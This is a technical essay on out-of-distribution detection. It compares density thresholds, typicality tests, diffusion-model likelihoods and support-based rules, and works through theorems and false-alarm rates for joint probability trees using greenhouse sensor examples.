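A detector can reject inputs with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density. The test that Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019 averages −log p(x) over a batch of inputs and rejects the batch if the average is too far from the entropy, which it estimates from in-distribution data. In the 100-dimensional example, −log p(x) at the origin is 50 nats from the entropy, or about seven standard deviations for a single draw, so the test rejects the origin even in a batch of one.

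But many foreign inputs have ordinary densities. For example, the point with 10 as its first feature and 0 for the other 99 has a squared length of 100, so its log-density is −141.9, the average for draws from the model. The test and a density threshold both accept it, although the chance of a given feature being at least ten standard deviations from its mean is about 10⁻²³. The model that cuts off every feature at four standard deviations gives it a density of zero.

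The same weakness appears with images. Serrà and colleagues tried a single-image version of the test with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The test raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.845 for house numbers (SVHN) but lowered it from 0.621 to 0.458 for faces. This is because the likelihoods of faces are much closer to the CIFAR-10 average. Under their other model, the average log-likelihood per dimension is −2.21 for CIFAR-10 test images, −2.42 for faces and −1.19 for house numbers. As Kirichenko and colleagues note, the test can't detect an OOD dataset whose likelihoods are distributed like those of the training data.

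Larger batches make small differences in the average easier to detect. Kirichenko and colleagues object that in most applications inputs don't arrive in batches that are entirely in-distribution or entirely OOD. A greenhouse with a broken sensor is an exception, because the sensor usually stays broken.

### Diffusion models and the state of the field

A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise from data in small steps, starting from pure Gaussian noise. This process can be rewritten as a continuous flow, so we can compute an input's density by following it back to the noise and adding up the changes in volume along the way. Diffusion models generate far better images than the flows of 2018, but their densities have the same flaw. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that image complexity affects these densities just as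 strongly. Kamkari and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.064 for SVHN against CIFAR-10, almost identical to the flow's 0.063.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, therefore trained a diffusion model on the internal features of ResNet-18, an image classifier, instead of on pixels. They compared it with leading detectors that use the same features. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the diffusion model's AUROC was 0.93 for SVHN. On OOD datasets that resemble CIFAR-10, it averaged 0.87, while the best competitor, which measures the distance to the nearest training examples, averaged 0.91. A Gaussian mixture on the same features reached only 0.63.

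They obtained a slightly better result, 0.89, by dropping the volume term and keeping only the density of the noise that the input maps to. This fits the 2018 experiments, in which the base density ranked house numbers slightly below photographs and the volume term reversed the order.

The approach did poorly on a harder dataset, ImageNet-200, which has 200 classes. The diffusion density scored 0.52 on similar OOD datasets, barely above chance, while the best competitor scored 0.84 and even a single Gaussian with independent features scored 0.71. Järve and colleagues suggest that their diffusion model was too small or poorly trained for 200 classes. They may be right, but an engineer with only in-distribution data would have had no warning that the method would fail. The good results also depend on the classifier, which used labeled images to learn which features matter.

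Later work has mostly replaced the density itself with typicality. *SCOPED* (2025) computes a ratio from the slope and curvature of a diffusion model's log-density. The raw ratio isn't comparable across datasets or models, so *SCOPED* fits a one-dimensional density to the ratios of in-distribution data and rejects inputs with unusual ratios. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the same kind of ratio to features from large pretrained networks. *LACToS* (2026) uses typicality to find anomalous regions within an image, and cites earlier evidence that typicality works better than likelihood for whole images.

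On a standard Gaussian, a ratio of this kind depends only on the distance from the origin, so it would also accept the point with one feature at 10 and the rest at 0. Some methods combine several measurements to catch more cases. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a benchmark on recordings of the brain's electrical activity, includes *density of states estimation*, which checks the log-density, the base density and the volume term separately against their usual ranges. All three would also fall within those ranges for that point.

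A flow should turn in-distribution data into independent standard Gaussian values, so *The Signal in the Noise* instead tests whether the values from a single input look like a sample from that distribution. The troublesome point would fail because 99 of its 100 values are identical. The method can still miss an OOD input if the flow turns it into ordinary-looking noise, and the paper mentions a detector that relies on diffusion models doing roughly that.

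## When is leaving the support a better alarm than low density?

Typicality, likelihood ratios and local dimension all replace the density with another score. The standard statistical method for choosing the best score requires information that a detector doesn't have.

Let P be the true distribution of in-distribution inputs, with density p, and let Q be the distribution of OOD inputs (the *out-distribution*), with density q. The best score is the ratio p(x)/q(x), with low values counting as OOD. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule with the same false-alarm rate has a higher detection rate. If in-distribution and OOD inputs are equally common, rejecting x when p(x) < q(x) gives the fewest errors.

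Suppose the greenhouse temperature normally has a mean of 22.5 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the sensor reports 18.5 °C. If the only possible fault is a dead heater, which lowers the mean to 15 °C, the reading's density is 1.6 times as high under the fault as in normal operation, so the best rule rejects it. If the only possible fault is a jammed vent, which raises the mean to 30 °C, the reading's density is about two million times as high in normal operation as under the fault, so the best rule accepts it.

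An engineer who doesn't know the fault has to guess q. Rejecting low densities amounts to guessing that q is the same everywhere, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. The background models and compressors used to correct the densities of images are other guesses at q. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that the ratio is therefore a principled method and not just a fix for failing models. They seem right, but how well the ratio detects faults depends on how good the guess is.

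### No detector works against every out-distribution

For any detector and any P, there is a Q against which the detector does no better than random guessing. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) proves this "no free lunch" theorem.

Let A be the set of inputs that the detector rejects. Its false-alarm rate is F = P(A) and its detection rate is D = Q(A). If half of all inputs are OOD, its error rate is

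½F + ½(1 − D) = ½(1 + F − D).

If the detector accepts any inputs, we can choose a Q that produces only accepted inputs. Then D = 0, so the error rate is at least ½, the error rate of a coin toss. If the detector accepts nothing, then F = D = 1 and the error rate is again ½.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove a version that covers every threshold at once. For almost any score, they construct a Q that differs from P but has the same score distribution, so the AUROC is 0.5.

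In one example, P consists of two independent standard Gaussian features. Each draw from Q is a draw from P moved onto the diagonal, at the same distance from the origin. The density under P depends only on that distance, so it can't separate P from Q, even though every input from Q has two equal features and almost no input from P does. The typicality test fails too, because it uses only the density.

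Both theorems hold even if the detector uses the exact P. More data or a better model can't remove these limits, so detection requires some assumption about Q.

### Rejecting everything outside the support

Let S be the support of P. If Q never produces an input in S, then rejecting every input outside S causes no errors. The false-alarm rate is the probability that P produces an input outside S, which is 0, and the detection rate is 1 − Q(S), which is 1. This holds for any such Q, so the same rule detects a dead heater, a fire or an unforeseen fault, provided none of them produces inputs in S.

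This fits with the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If the supports are disjoint, p/q is zero at every input Q can produce and infinite at every input P can produce, so the best test is the same for every such Q. Seleznova and colleagues call inputs outside S *guaranteed* OOD and propose that detectors aim to recover S. They object to the ratio because its result for a fixed input changes with Q, as it did for the 18.5 °C reading, although Q does not affect how well a model handles that input.

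When the supports are disjoint, a threshold on the exact density can't improve on the zero rule, which rejects only inputs with zero density, and it can do worse. Suppose the voltage across the greenhouse heater, scaled to run from 0 to 1, has density p(x) = 2x. A threshold of 0.1 rejects voltages below 0.05, which make up 0.05², or 0.25%, of ordinary readings. Any positive threshold rejects some ordinary readings here, because the density falls to zero as x approaches 0. If the density stayed above 0.5 throughout the support, a threshold of 0.1 would reject the same readings as the zero rule.

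The zero rule is also useful when the assumption is only partly true. If 20% of the inputs from Q fall inside S, the rule still detects the other 80%, and its false-alarm rate stays at zero.

### Changing how the inputs are measured

Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit divides every density by the same number, so it doesn't affect which readings have the lowest density. Other conversions do. If f is an invertible function with a positive slope and Y = f(X), then

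p_Y(f(x)) = p_X(x) / f′(x).

The density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together. Le Lan and Dinh use this to argue that even a perfect density model can't guarantee good detection.

The heater's power is proportional to the square of its voltage, so an engineer could log Y = X² instead of X without losing any information. Dividing X's density, 2x, by the slope of x², also 2x, gives Y a density of 1 everywhere from 0 to 1. The table also includes X⁴, for which the slope is 4x³.

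| Voltage x | Density of X | Density of X² | Density of X⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A voltage of 0.05 looks less usual than 0.9 on the original scale, equally usual after squaring, and much more usual on the last scale.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that if the density is positive throughout a convex region, then for any continuous score that stays above some positive constant, an invertible change of variables can make every point's density equal to its score. With two or more variables, another change of variables can swap the densities of any two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. They therefore propose that, given unlimited data, a detector's results should not depend on how the inputs are represented. Neither density thresholds nor typicality tests meet this standard.

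They also give an example with colors, where the ordinary representation is already misleading. Nearly all the pixels in an image are close to black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark gray. The white pixels stand out to the eye, but they all fall in a tiny region of color space, so their density is as high as that of the black ones. A density threshold can therefore reject only the gray.

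Points with zero density still have zero density after any such change of variables, because zero divided by a positive slope is zero. For example, a voltage of 1.2 is outside the original support, and its square, 1.44, is outside the new support. Zhang and colleagues make this point in reply to Le Lan and Dinh, whose theorems assume that the density is positive everywhere. The ratio p/q also stays the same, because the change divides both densities by the same slope.

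The change must be invertible on OOD inputs as well as ordinary ones. If someone wires the sensor backwards and it reports −0.5, squaring gives 0.25, which looks normal.

The result also concerns the true support rather than a learned one. A joint probability tree measures impurity by variance, so training it on power instead of voltage could produce different splits and therefore different boxes.

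### Overlap or estimation error

Researchers disagree about whether real distributions have disjoint supports. If the supports overlap, every detector will make some errors. Suppose ordinary temperatures are uniform between 18 and 27 °C and a faulty thermometer's readings are uniform between 25 and 34 °C. The zero rule then detects 78% of the faulty readings with no false alarms. Catching the other 22% would require rejecting every reading above 25 °C, including 22% of ordinary readings.

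Zhang and colleagues prove that overlap causes some error whenever P and Q share a region where both spread their probability. The result does not cover a thermometer stuck at exactly 22 °C. Its reading is inside the support, but if ordinary temperatures vary continuously, a rule that rejects only that exact value makes no errors.

Zhang and colleagues argue mainly against the *typical set hypothesis*, which holds that house numbers have high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs but lie outside its typical set. This requires the supports of the two distributions to overlap. They find this implausible, because nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with infinitely many samples. They therefore attribute the models' high densities for house numbers to estimation error.

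They also argue that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Consider 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The typical sequences have about 75 heads, so the all-heads sequence is not typical, although it is about 8.5 × 10¹¹ times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. If we replace one typical sequence with the all-heads sequence, the new set is the same size and slightly more probable, so size and probability give no reason to prefer the original set.

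Another of their arguments is weaker. They show that if supports overlap, a wrong model can detect OOD data better than the true density. They treat a published Glow model as the true distribution and train a second, worse Glow on 40,000 of its samples. With celebrity faces as the OOD data, the true density has an AUROC of 0.96 and the worse model 0.98. They take this as a reason to doubt that relevant out-distributions overlap with the training distribution. But the optimal score for overlapping supports is p/q rather than the density, so it's not surprising that a wrong density sometimes comes closer to it than the true density does.

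The error can be tiny, as with the needle-shaped component in Kamkari and colleagues' mixture. Zhang and colleagues give a discrete example. P is uniform over a million inputs, and a model assigns 1% of the probability to 10,000 foreign inputs instead. Each foreign input has a probability of 0.01/10,000 = 10⁻⁶, while each ordinary input has 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. Every foreign input is therefore more likely than every ordinary one, so the AUROC is 0, but the average log-likelihood of ordinary data falls by only 0.01, from −13.8155 to −13.8255. With 100 foreign inputs, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough, and the log-likelihood falls by only 0.0001.

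The zero rule would fail on this model as well. Zhang and colleagues note that maximum likelihood rules out zero density at any input in the data, so it favors models that spread their probability too widely. They also trained an image model on clothing while pushing down its density on handwritten digits. The AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. This kind of model can therefore be a good detector, but training it to be one required examples of the OOD data.

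Nalisnick and colleagues report that the success of their typicality test on the same pair of datasets varies drastically between kinds of model, which also suggests estimation error. If house numbers had a high density under the true distribution, accurate models should all assign them one. This evidence isn't conclusive, and Zhang and colleagues admit that nobody can test whether the supports are disjoint.

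As Le Lan and Dinh object, even the slightest Gaussian noise gives every image a positive density and so makes the supports overlap, but this has little practical effect on the error rate. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one gray level, and a photograph differs from a house number by 50 gray levels in each of its 3,072 values. Noise that turns one into the other has a density about e⁻³⁸⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ times the peak, so no camera will ever produce it.

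The objection does remove the exact zeros, though, so an engineer would have to replace S with a region that contains, say, 99.99% of the probability. Many regions do, and choosing the one where the density is highest makes the result depend again on how we measure the inputs.

### What can be learned from samples

Even if the supports are disjoint, a detector has to learn S from a finite sample. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) study when this is possible in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. Their learner receives samples only from P and outputs a set of inputs to accept. Detection is *uniformly learnable* if some fixed number of samples is enough for every P and Q that satisfy the assumptions. It is *non-uniformly learnable* if the learner always finishes with a good detector, but the number of samples it needs depends on P and has no general limit.

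| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | Not in general | Not in general |
| Supports more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | If the diameter of S is also below a known limit |
| Disjoint supports, and P or Q has a density that changes gradually | Yes | If the diameter of S is also below a known limit |
| Disjoint supports and convex S | Not in general with two or more variables | Not in general with two or more variables |
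| Disjoint supports, convex S, and P has a density | Yes | Not in general with two or more variables |

The first row may be surprising, since a perfect rule exists whenever the supports are disjoint. Suppose a sensor can report two million different values. A healthy sensor reports half of them, chosen without any pattern, and a faulty one reports the other half. A rule that accepts only the healthy half would make no errors, but a learner given 1,000 readings sees at most 1,000 of those values and learns nothing about the rest. With infinitely many possible values, the learner might never be able to stop safely. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if a share α of inputs is OOD, no learner can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α) for every pair of disjoint supports. For α = 10%, this bound is 9%, while accepting every input gives an error rate of 10%.

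A gap of more than τ between the supports solves this problem, because the learner can then accept every input within τ of a training sample. None of these inputs can be OOD, so the learner detects every OOD input from the start, and its false-alarm rate falls as the training samples fill S.

The limit on the diameter lets us calculate how many samples are enough. With τ = 1 °C, we can divide the range from 18 to 27 °C into 9 cells of width 1, and one training reading in a cell covers it. With ten such sensors, a cell of diameter 1 has sides of about 0.32, so we need 29 intervals per sensor, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ cells in total. P may leave almost all of these cells empty, but a guarantee that holds for every P can't rely on that.

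The "gradual" condition in the table is *Hölder continuity*, which limits how fast a density can change with distance. If Q's density meets this condition and is zero on S, it must stay low near S, so small balls around the training samples contain few OOD inputs. If P's density meets it, the learner can instead estimate that density and accept the regions where it is clearly above zero. A uniform distribution doesn't meet the condition, because its density jumps at the edges.

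If S is convex, it contains the convex hull of the training samples, so the learner can accept the hull without accepting any OOD input. But the learner can still reject nearly all in-distribution inputs. For example, if almost all of the probability lies on the rim of a disc, the hull of any finite sample is a polygon that misses almost all of the rim. This cannot happen if P has a density.

Joint probability trees accept boxes instead of balls or hulls. If the part of S that belongs to a leaf is a box, the range of the leaf's training data lies inside it, so the leaf never accepts anything outside S. If that part has another shape, the leaf may accept points outside S, even when S is convex, because a box can extend beyond the hull of its data. A tree also has no margin like τ around its data unless the engineer adds one.

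### OOD inputs inside the support

Even when S is known exactly, the support rule accepts every OOD input that falls inside S, such as the readings from a jammed vent or a stuck thermometer.

The zero rule also accepts rare combinations of values within one box. Suppose a tree's summer leaf covers temperatures of 24 to 27 °C and humidities of 50% to 90%. Only 2% of its readings are above 26.5 °C, and only 2% have a humidity above 85%. The leaf treats the two as independent, so it gives the combination a probability of 0.0004. This corner makes up 1/48 of the box, so its average density is only about 2% of the average over the whole box. A density threshold could reject readings in this corner.

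Whether the model should accept hot, humid readings depends on the greenhouse. If hot air there is always dry, the combination is outside the true support, and a tree with smaller leaves might exclude it. If the combination is possible but rare, a rule that never raises false alarms should accept it, and the engineer has to decide whether it's worth investigating. D'Angelo and Henning would count both cases as OOD if the combination is unlikely enough.

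Seleznova and colleagues avoid this problem by redefining the in-distribution as the inputs that the model can classify correctly, so any input inside the support is harmless by definition. This makes sense for a classifier of photographs, because a picture of a cat should get the same label whatever its source. It works less well for the greenhouse. If the sensor is stuck at 22 °C while the air is at 10 °C, the heating controller responds correctly to the reading, but the plants still get too cold.

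An engineer can combine the rules by treating zero density as an alarm and low density as a warning. The density threshold then adds false alarms, and it helps only with faults that produce readings inside the support. If the engineer has logs of a particular fault, they can train a second circuit on those logs to estimate q, and p/q will usually be a better score than p for that fault.

### Sensors, tables and images

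For sensor data, whether leaving the support is the better alarm depends on the fault. A fire or a broken interlock produces readings far outside the support, so it is reasonable to assume disjoint supports. But if ordinary temperatures are uniform between 18 and 27 °C, a thermometer that has drifted upward by 0.5 °C gives readings uniform between 18.5 and 27.5 °C, and only 5.6% of them fall outside the support.

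The zero rule, which flags any reading outside the support, has no false alarms on single readings and so has none on batches, which means an engineer can apply it to as many readings as necessary. The chance that at least one of 100 independent drifted readings falls outside the support is 99.7%. With a density threshold, the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of readings. The zero rule avoids this only if the true support is known, because even a small false-alarm rate would add up over a batch.

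In tabular data, disjoint supports are plausible for errors that break a rule, such as a discharge date before the admission date. They are much less plausible when the population changes. Garov and Chaudhuri mention medical classifiers that encounter patients from a different demographic. If a hospital starts to see more patients over 80, almost every new patient could also have come from the old population. The support rule would accept nearly all of them, and a test on single patients couldn't do much better. Detecting the change in the mix would require testing a batch of patients together.

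Disjoint supports are most plausible for images with different content, such as photographs of animals and house numbers. Garov and Chaudhuri expect a gap between supports where the data differ in meaning or style, or after a suitably trained network has turned the data into features. But the support of a set of photographs is a complicated shape in thousands of dimensions, and boxes approximate it poorly.

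Seleznova and colleagues describe a test that suits some of these shapes better. They compute features of each input and find the smallest linear subspace that contains the features of all in-distribution inputs. They prove that any input whose features lie outside this subspace is outside the support, as long as the features vary continuously at that input. For two thermometers that always agree, the subspace is the line where both readings are equal. A reading of 20 °C on one and 23 °C on the other is off the line, so the test rejects it. A tree would need many small boxes to do the same. However, an input on the line may still be OOD. If both thermometers reported 61 °C, this test would accept the readings even though a range check would reject them.

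For images, the features are the gradients of a neural network's output with respect to its weights. In a trained classifier, these gradients lie close to, but not exactly in, a subspace with about as many dimensions as there are classes. The practical detector therefore measures how much of the gradient falls inside the subspace and compares this with a threshold. With a pretrained network and CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the detector's AUROC averages 0.94 over six OOD datasets, compared with 0.95 for the best rival. A theory based on support can therefore lead to a competitive image detector, but this one still requires choosing a threshold, as a density-based detector does.

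## How often does a model with bounded support reject ordinary data?

The zero rule raises no false alarms if the model's support matches the true one. But a joint probability tree estimates the support, using the smallest and largest training values in each leaf as limits, so ordinary readings sometimes fall outside it. How often this happens depends mainly on the number of training samples in the leaf and the number of features.

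### The chance of falling outside the training range

Suppose a leaf contains n temperature readings, drawn independently from a continuous distribution, and one more reading arrives from the same distribution. Each of the n + 1 readings is equally likely to be the highest, so the new one is the highest with probability 1/(n + 1). It is the lowest with the same probability. It therefore falls outside the training range with probability

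2/(n + 1).

The rejection rate is 20% with 9 training readings and 2% with 99. The shape of the distribution doesn't affect it. Rounding can only lower the rate, as long as the software accepts a reading equal to the training maximum.

A leaf rejects an input if any of its d features is out of range. Each feature stays in range with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1), so if the features are independent, the false-alarm rate is

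1 − ((n − 1)/(n + 1))ᵈ.

| Samples in the leaf | 1 feature | 10 features | 64 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 18% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.3% |

If the features are dependent, the rate is at most 2d/(n + 1), because the chance that at least one feature is out of range can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. Dependence often lowers the rate. For example, if 64 sensors always give the same reading, they all go out of range together, and the rate is the same as for one sensor.

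These rates are averages over all the training sets the grower might have collected, and a particular training set can do worse. In 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks worked out how many samples are needed for a *tolerance interval*, a range that contains a given share of the distribution with a given confidence. If the interval runs from the smallest sample to the largest, the chance that it contains less than a share q of the distribution is

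n qⁿ⁻¹ − (n − 1) qⁿ.

With 100 readings, the average false-alarm rate is 2%, but there is a 3.7% chance that the true rate is above 5%. The grower needs 93 readings to be 95% sure that the rate is at most 5%, and 473 to be 95% sure that it is at most 1%.

All of this assumes independent readings from an unchanging distribution. Readings taken a minute apart are very similar, so 1,000 of them may cover much less of the range than 1,000 independent ones would.

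### Why finer trees reject more

In these formulas, n is the number of samples in one leaf, not in the whole training set. Suppose the grower has 10,000 independent readings from ten sensors. The false-alarm rate is about 0.2% for a tree with a single leaf, 2% with 10 equal leaves, 18% with 100, and 87% with 1,000 leaves of ten readings each.

The extra false alarms come from thin strips along the cuts and from tighter limits on the other features. If the tree cuts the temperature at 19.5 °C, one leaf might stop at 19.48 °C and the next start at 19.51 °C. An ordinary reading of 19.50 °C then has density zero, although it lies in the middle of a dense cluster. A cut through a true gap causes no false alarms of this kind, because ordinary readings never fall there. The formula treats the cuts as fixed in advance, so it can overestimate the false alarms from a tree whose cuts mostly follow gaps.

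### Zeros in the joint probability tree experiments

Nyga and colleagues trained trees on eight public datasets, keeping 10% of each for testing. The table gives the percentage of test samples with a likelihood of zero. Each column is for a different minimum share of the training data per leaf. At 90%, the tree has only one leaf.

| Dataset | Examples | Variables | 90% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
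|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Evaluation | 1,728 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wine Quality | 6,497 | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Abalone | 4,177 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Iris | 150 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 27 | 67 | 100 |
| Bank Marketing | 45,211 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 32 | 73 |
| Adult | 32,561 | 15 | 49 | 58 | 64 | 70 | 81 | 93 |
| Wine | 178 | 13 | 56 | 83 | 94 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
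| Dry Bean | 13,611 | 17 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 96 |

These test samples are all in-distribution, so the percentages are false-alarm rates for the zero rule. The rates rise steeply for most datasets as the leaves get smaller, and they never fall.

The formula fits some of the datasets fairly well. For Iris, which has four numeric measurements and 135 training flowers, the formula with leaves of the smallest permitted size gives 26%, 44%, 68% and 99% in the last four columns, compared with observed rates of 20%, 27%, 67% and 100%. With only 15 test flowers, each one changes the observed rate by almost 7 percentage points. For the eight numeric features of Abalone, a dataset of shellfish measurements, the formula gives 4%, 8% and 34% in the last three columns, about twice the observed rates. An overestimate is expected because many leaves are larger than the minimum and the features are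 strongly dependent; for example, longer shells are usually heavier.

The formula can't explain the rates in the last four rows. Even if every variable were numeric, the bound 2d/(n + 1) for a single leaf would be about 0.1% for Bank Marketing (observed 7%) and Adult (observed 49%), 0.3% for Dry Bean (observed 95%) and 16% for Wine (observed 56%).

The model sizes suggest a different cause. The software seems to have treated columns of whole numbers as categories, with one table entry for every whole number in the column's range. For Bank Marketing, the one-leaf tree has a size of 116,433, and the size of every larger tree is an exact multiple of that number, so each leaf takes up the same space whatever data it contains. A table with one entry for each possible category would have a constant size like this, whereas fitted curves would vary in size from leaf to leaf.

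The Dry Bean dataset supports this explanation. It includes each bean's area in pixels, which ranges from 20,420 to 254,616, and the area of its convex hull, which ranges from 20,684 to 263,261. One entry for each whole number in both ranges would make 476,775 entries, close to the one-leaf tree's size of 476,858. There are only about 12,250 training beans for 234,197 possible areas, so most new beans have an area that no training bean had. The tree gives them probability zero even if their area is in the middle of the range.

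An engineer can estimate the rate of this kind of false alarm before training. By the same symmetry as before, the chance that a new value has never occurred is the expected share of values that occur exactly once in a sample of n + 1. If 80% of the values in a column are unique, roughly 80% of new inputs will have an unseen value there. Declaring the column numeric solves the problem, because the density is then positive between the observed values. The high rates in the last four rows therefore probably result more from how the software encoded the data than from bounded support.

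### Average likelihoods with zeros

Researchers usually compare density models by their average log-likelihood on test data. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single test sample outside the support makes the average minus infinity, however well the model fits the other samples. A model that gives 999 samples a log-density of −5 and one sample a density of zero therefore scores lower than a model that gives all 1,000 samples a log-density of −500.

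Nyga and colleagues report finite average test log-likelihoods for trees that give some test samples zero likelihood, so they must have left those samples out. The average for the one-leaf Dry Bean tree, −16.98, describes only the 5% of test beans that the tree accepts. On Iris, the average rises from −5.63 with one leaf to −1.2 with a minimum leaf size of 5%, but the second figure covers only 5 of the 15 test flowers because the tree gives the other ten a density of zero. These averages therefore can't support the claim that smaller leaves fit test data better. A fair comparison would report the share of zeros next to the average, or score every model after changing it so that no test sample gets a density of zero.

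### Larger leaves and padded intervals

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to require more samples in each leaf. To keep the rate at or below 1% with ten features, 2d/(n + 1) must be at most 0.01, so each leaf needs at least 1,999 samples. If the minimum leaf size is 1% of the training set, the training set needs about 200,000 readings. With less data, the tree must have fewer leaves, and it may no longer separate winter from summer or exclude the gap between them.

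*Padding* widens every interval instead. In arf, for example, an epsilon of 0.1 makes every range 10% wider. How much it helps depends on the tails of the distribution. If a feature is uniform and we pad each side by a fraction c of the observed range, the false-alarm rate falls from 2/(n + 1) to

2/((n + 1)(1 + c)ⁿ⁻¹).

With 100 samples and an epsilon of 0.1, c is 0.05 and the rate for ten independent features falls from 18% to 0.16%. For ten Gaussian features, the same padding reduces the rate only to about 10%, because a Gaussian is unbounded and the largest of 100 samples is often well below the values that later samples reach.

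Padding makes it harder to detect faults that move readings only slightly outside the normal range, such as a thermometer that has drifted by half a degree. It also enlarges the accepted region by a larger factor when there are more features. An epsilon of 0.1 multiplies the volume of a box by 2.6 with ten features and by about 450 with 64.

Stretching a range in proportion to its width has no effect if the width is zero, as with a pixel that is blank in every training image that reaches a given leaf of the tree. The software from Joint Probability Trees can model such a variable as a *Dirac impulse*, which puts all the probability on a single value. To accept a faint speck there, the engineer would need a margin in absolute units, such as one gray level.

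*Smoothing* is the equivalent of padding for categories. The alpha parameter of arf adds a small count to every category the splits allow, which can remove useful zeros. Suppose a tree splits the greenhouse log on the heater, and one leaf holds 400 readings with the heater on and the vent shut. Adding 0.1 to the count for each vent position gives "open" a probability of 0.1/400.2, or about 0.025%. The zero rule then cannot detect a broken interlock unless the tree also splits on the vent.

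### Mixing in a broad component

An engineer can also remove all the zeros by mixing the tree with a broad distribution u:

p′(x) = (1 − λ) p(x) + λ u(x).

With λ = 0.01, this lowers the log-density of an accepted input by at most about 0.01 nats, and the average log-likelihood is finite if u is positive at every test sample. But the engineer now has to choose a threshold, and the result depends on the shape of u.

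Suppose a tree for the greenhouse has leaves covering 18 to 21 °C and 24 to 27 °C, and u is uniform from 0 to 100 °C. The mixture gives 22.5, 27.3 and 61 °C the same density, 0.0001. A threshold of 0.001 rejects all three, as the zero rule did, so the false-alarm rate hasn't changed. A threshold below 0.0001 accepts everything from 0 to 100 °C.

Adding a Gaussian component lets the detector accept readings just outside the support while still rejecting distant ones. With a mean of 22.5 °C and a standard deviation of 3 °C, the component contributes a density of about 0.0004 at 27.3 °C and 2 × 10⁻³⁹ at 61 °C, so a threshold of 10⁻⁶ accepts the normal reading and rejects the fire. But its density is highest at 22.5 °C, in the middle of the gap, so the detector loses the ability to reject readings there, which was the tree's main advantage over a single Gaussian.

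### Setting the margin on held-out data

The engineer can use held-out data to decide how much padding is enough. Suppose they set aside 999 ordinary readings before training. For each reading, they compute the smallest fraction c by which they would have to pad every interval on each side for the reading to fall inside some leaf. Readings already inside a leaf get c = 0. They then use the tenth-largest c as the margin.

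A new ordinary reading needs a larger margin only if its c is among the ten largest of the 1,000 values, which happens with probability at most 1%. The same symmetry gave 2/(n + 1), but here the bound holds for any tree and any dependence between features, provided the new reading comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Testing the trained tree on held-out data also catches mistakes such as treating bean areas as categories, because most of the held-out beans would then need an infinite margin.

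The 999 readings are no longer available for training, and the margin may be too large to be useful. If c is 0.5, the two greenhouse leaves, each 3 °C wide, grow by 1.5 °C on each side and close the gap between them. The margin limits only the false-alarm rate and doesn't guarantee any particular detection rate.

Faulty readings in the held-out data may inflate the margin. *Conformal Robust Set Estimation* (2026) proves that, for sets with a calibrated threshold, the damage grows at most in proportion to the contaminated share, whether the threshold is fixed on clean data or recalibrated on contaminated data.

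### Older methods of estimating a support

*Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function* (2019) traces support estimation back to the 1960s. Early work led to estimators based on convex hulls, which suit convex supports, and on unions of balls, which can follow other shapes.

In *Detection of Abnormal Behavior Via Nonparametric Estimation of the Support*, Devroye and Wise (1980) estimated the support as the union of balls of equal radius, one around each training sample. A detector rejects a new input if it lies outside all the balls. If two thermometers always agree, small balls around their paired readings form a narrow band along the diagonal.

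The method needs large balls when there are many features. Suppose 1,000 training samples are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1. For a ball to contain one training sample on average, its radius must be 0.0005 with one feature and about 0.46 with ten. With ten features, balls near a face of the cube therefore extend almost half a side length beyond it. Even then, the detector rejects at least 37% of ordinary inputs because they have no training sample within that radius. A single box around the same samples would reject only 2% of ordinary inputs, because the true support happens to be a box.

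The known convergence rates get worse in the same way. The 2019 paper cites a result that, under certain conditions on the support's shape, the error of Devroye and Wise's estimate shrinks at a rate of

(log n / n)^(1/p),

where p is the number of features. The error here is the *Hausdorff distance*, the farthest that any point of either set lies from the other set. Ignoring constant factors, the expression falls to 0.1 at about 650 samples with two features and at about 260 billion with ten. A better algorithm can't avoid this entirely. The paper also cites a lower bound on the volume that an estimator wrongly includes or excludes, and the exponent in that bound also shrinks as p grows.

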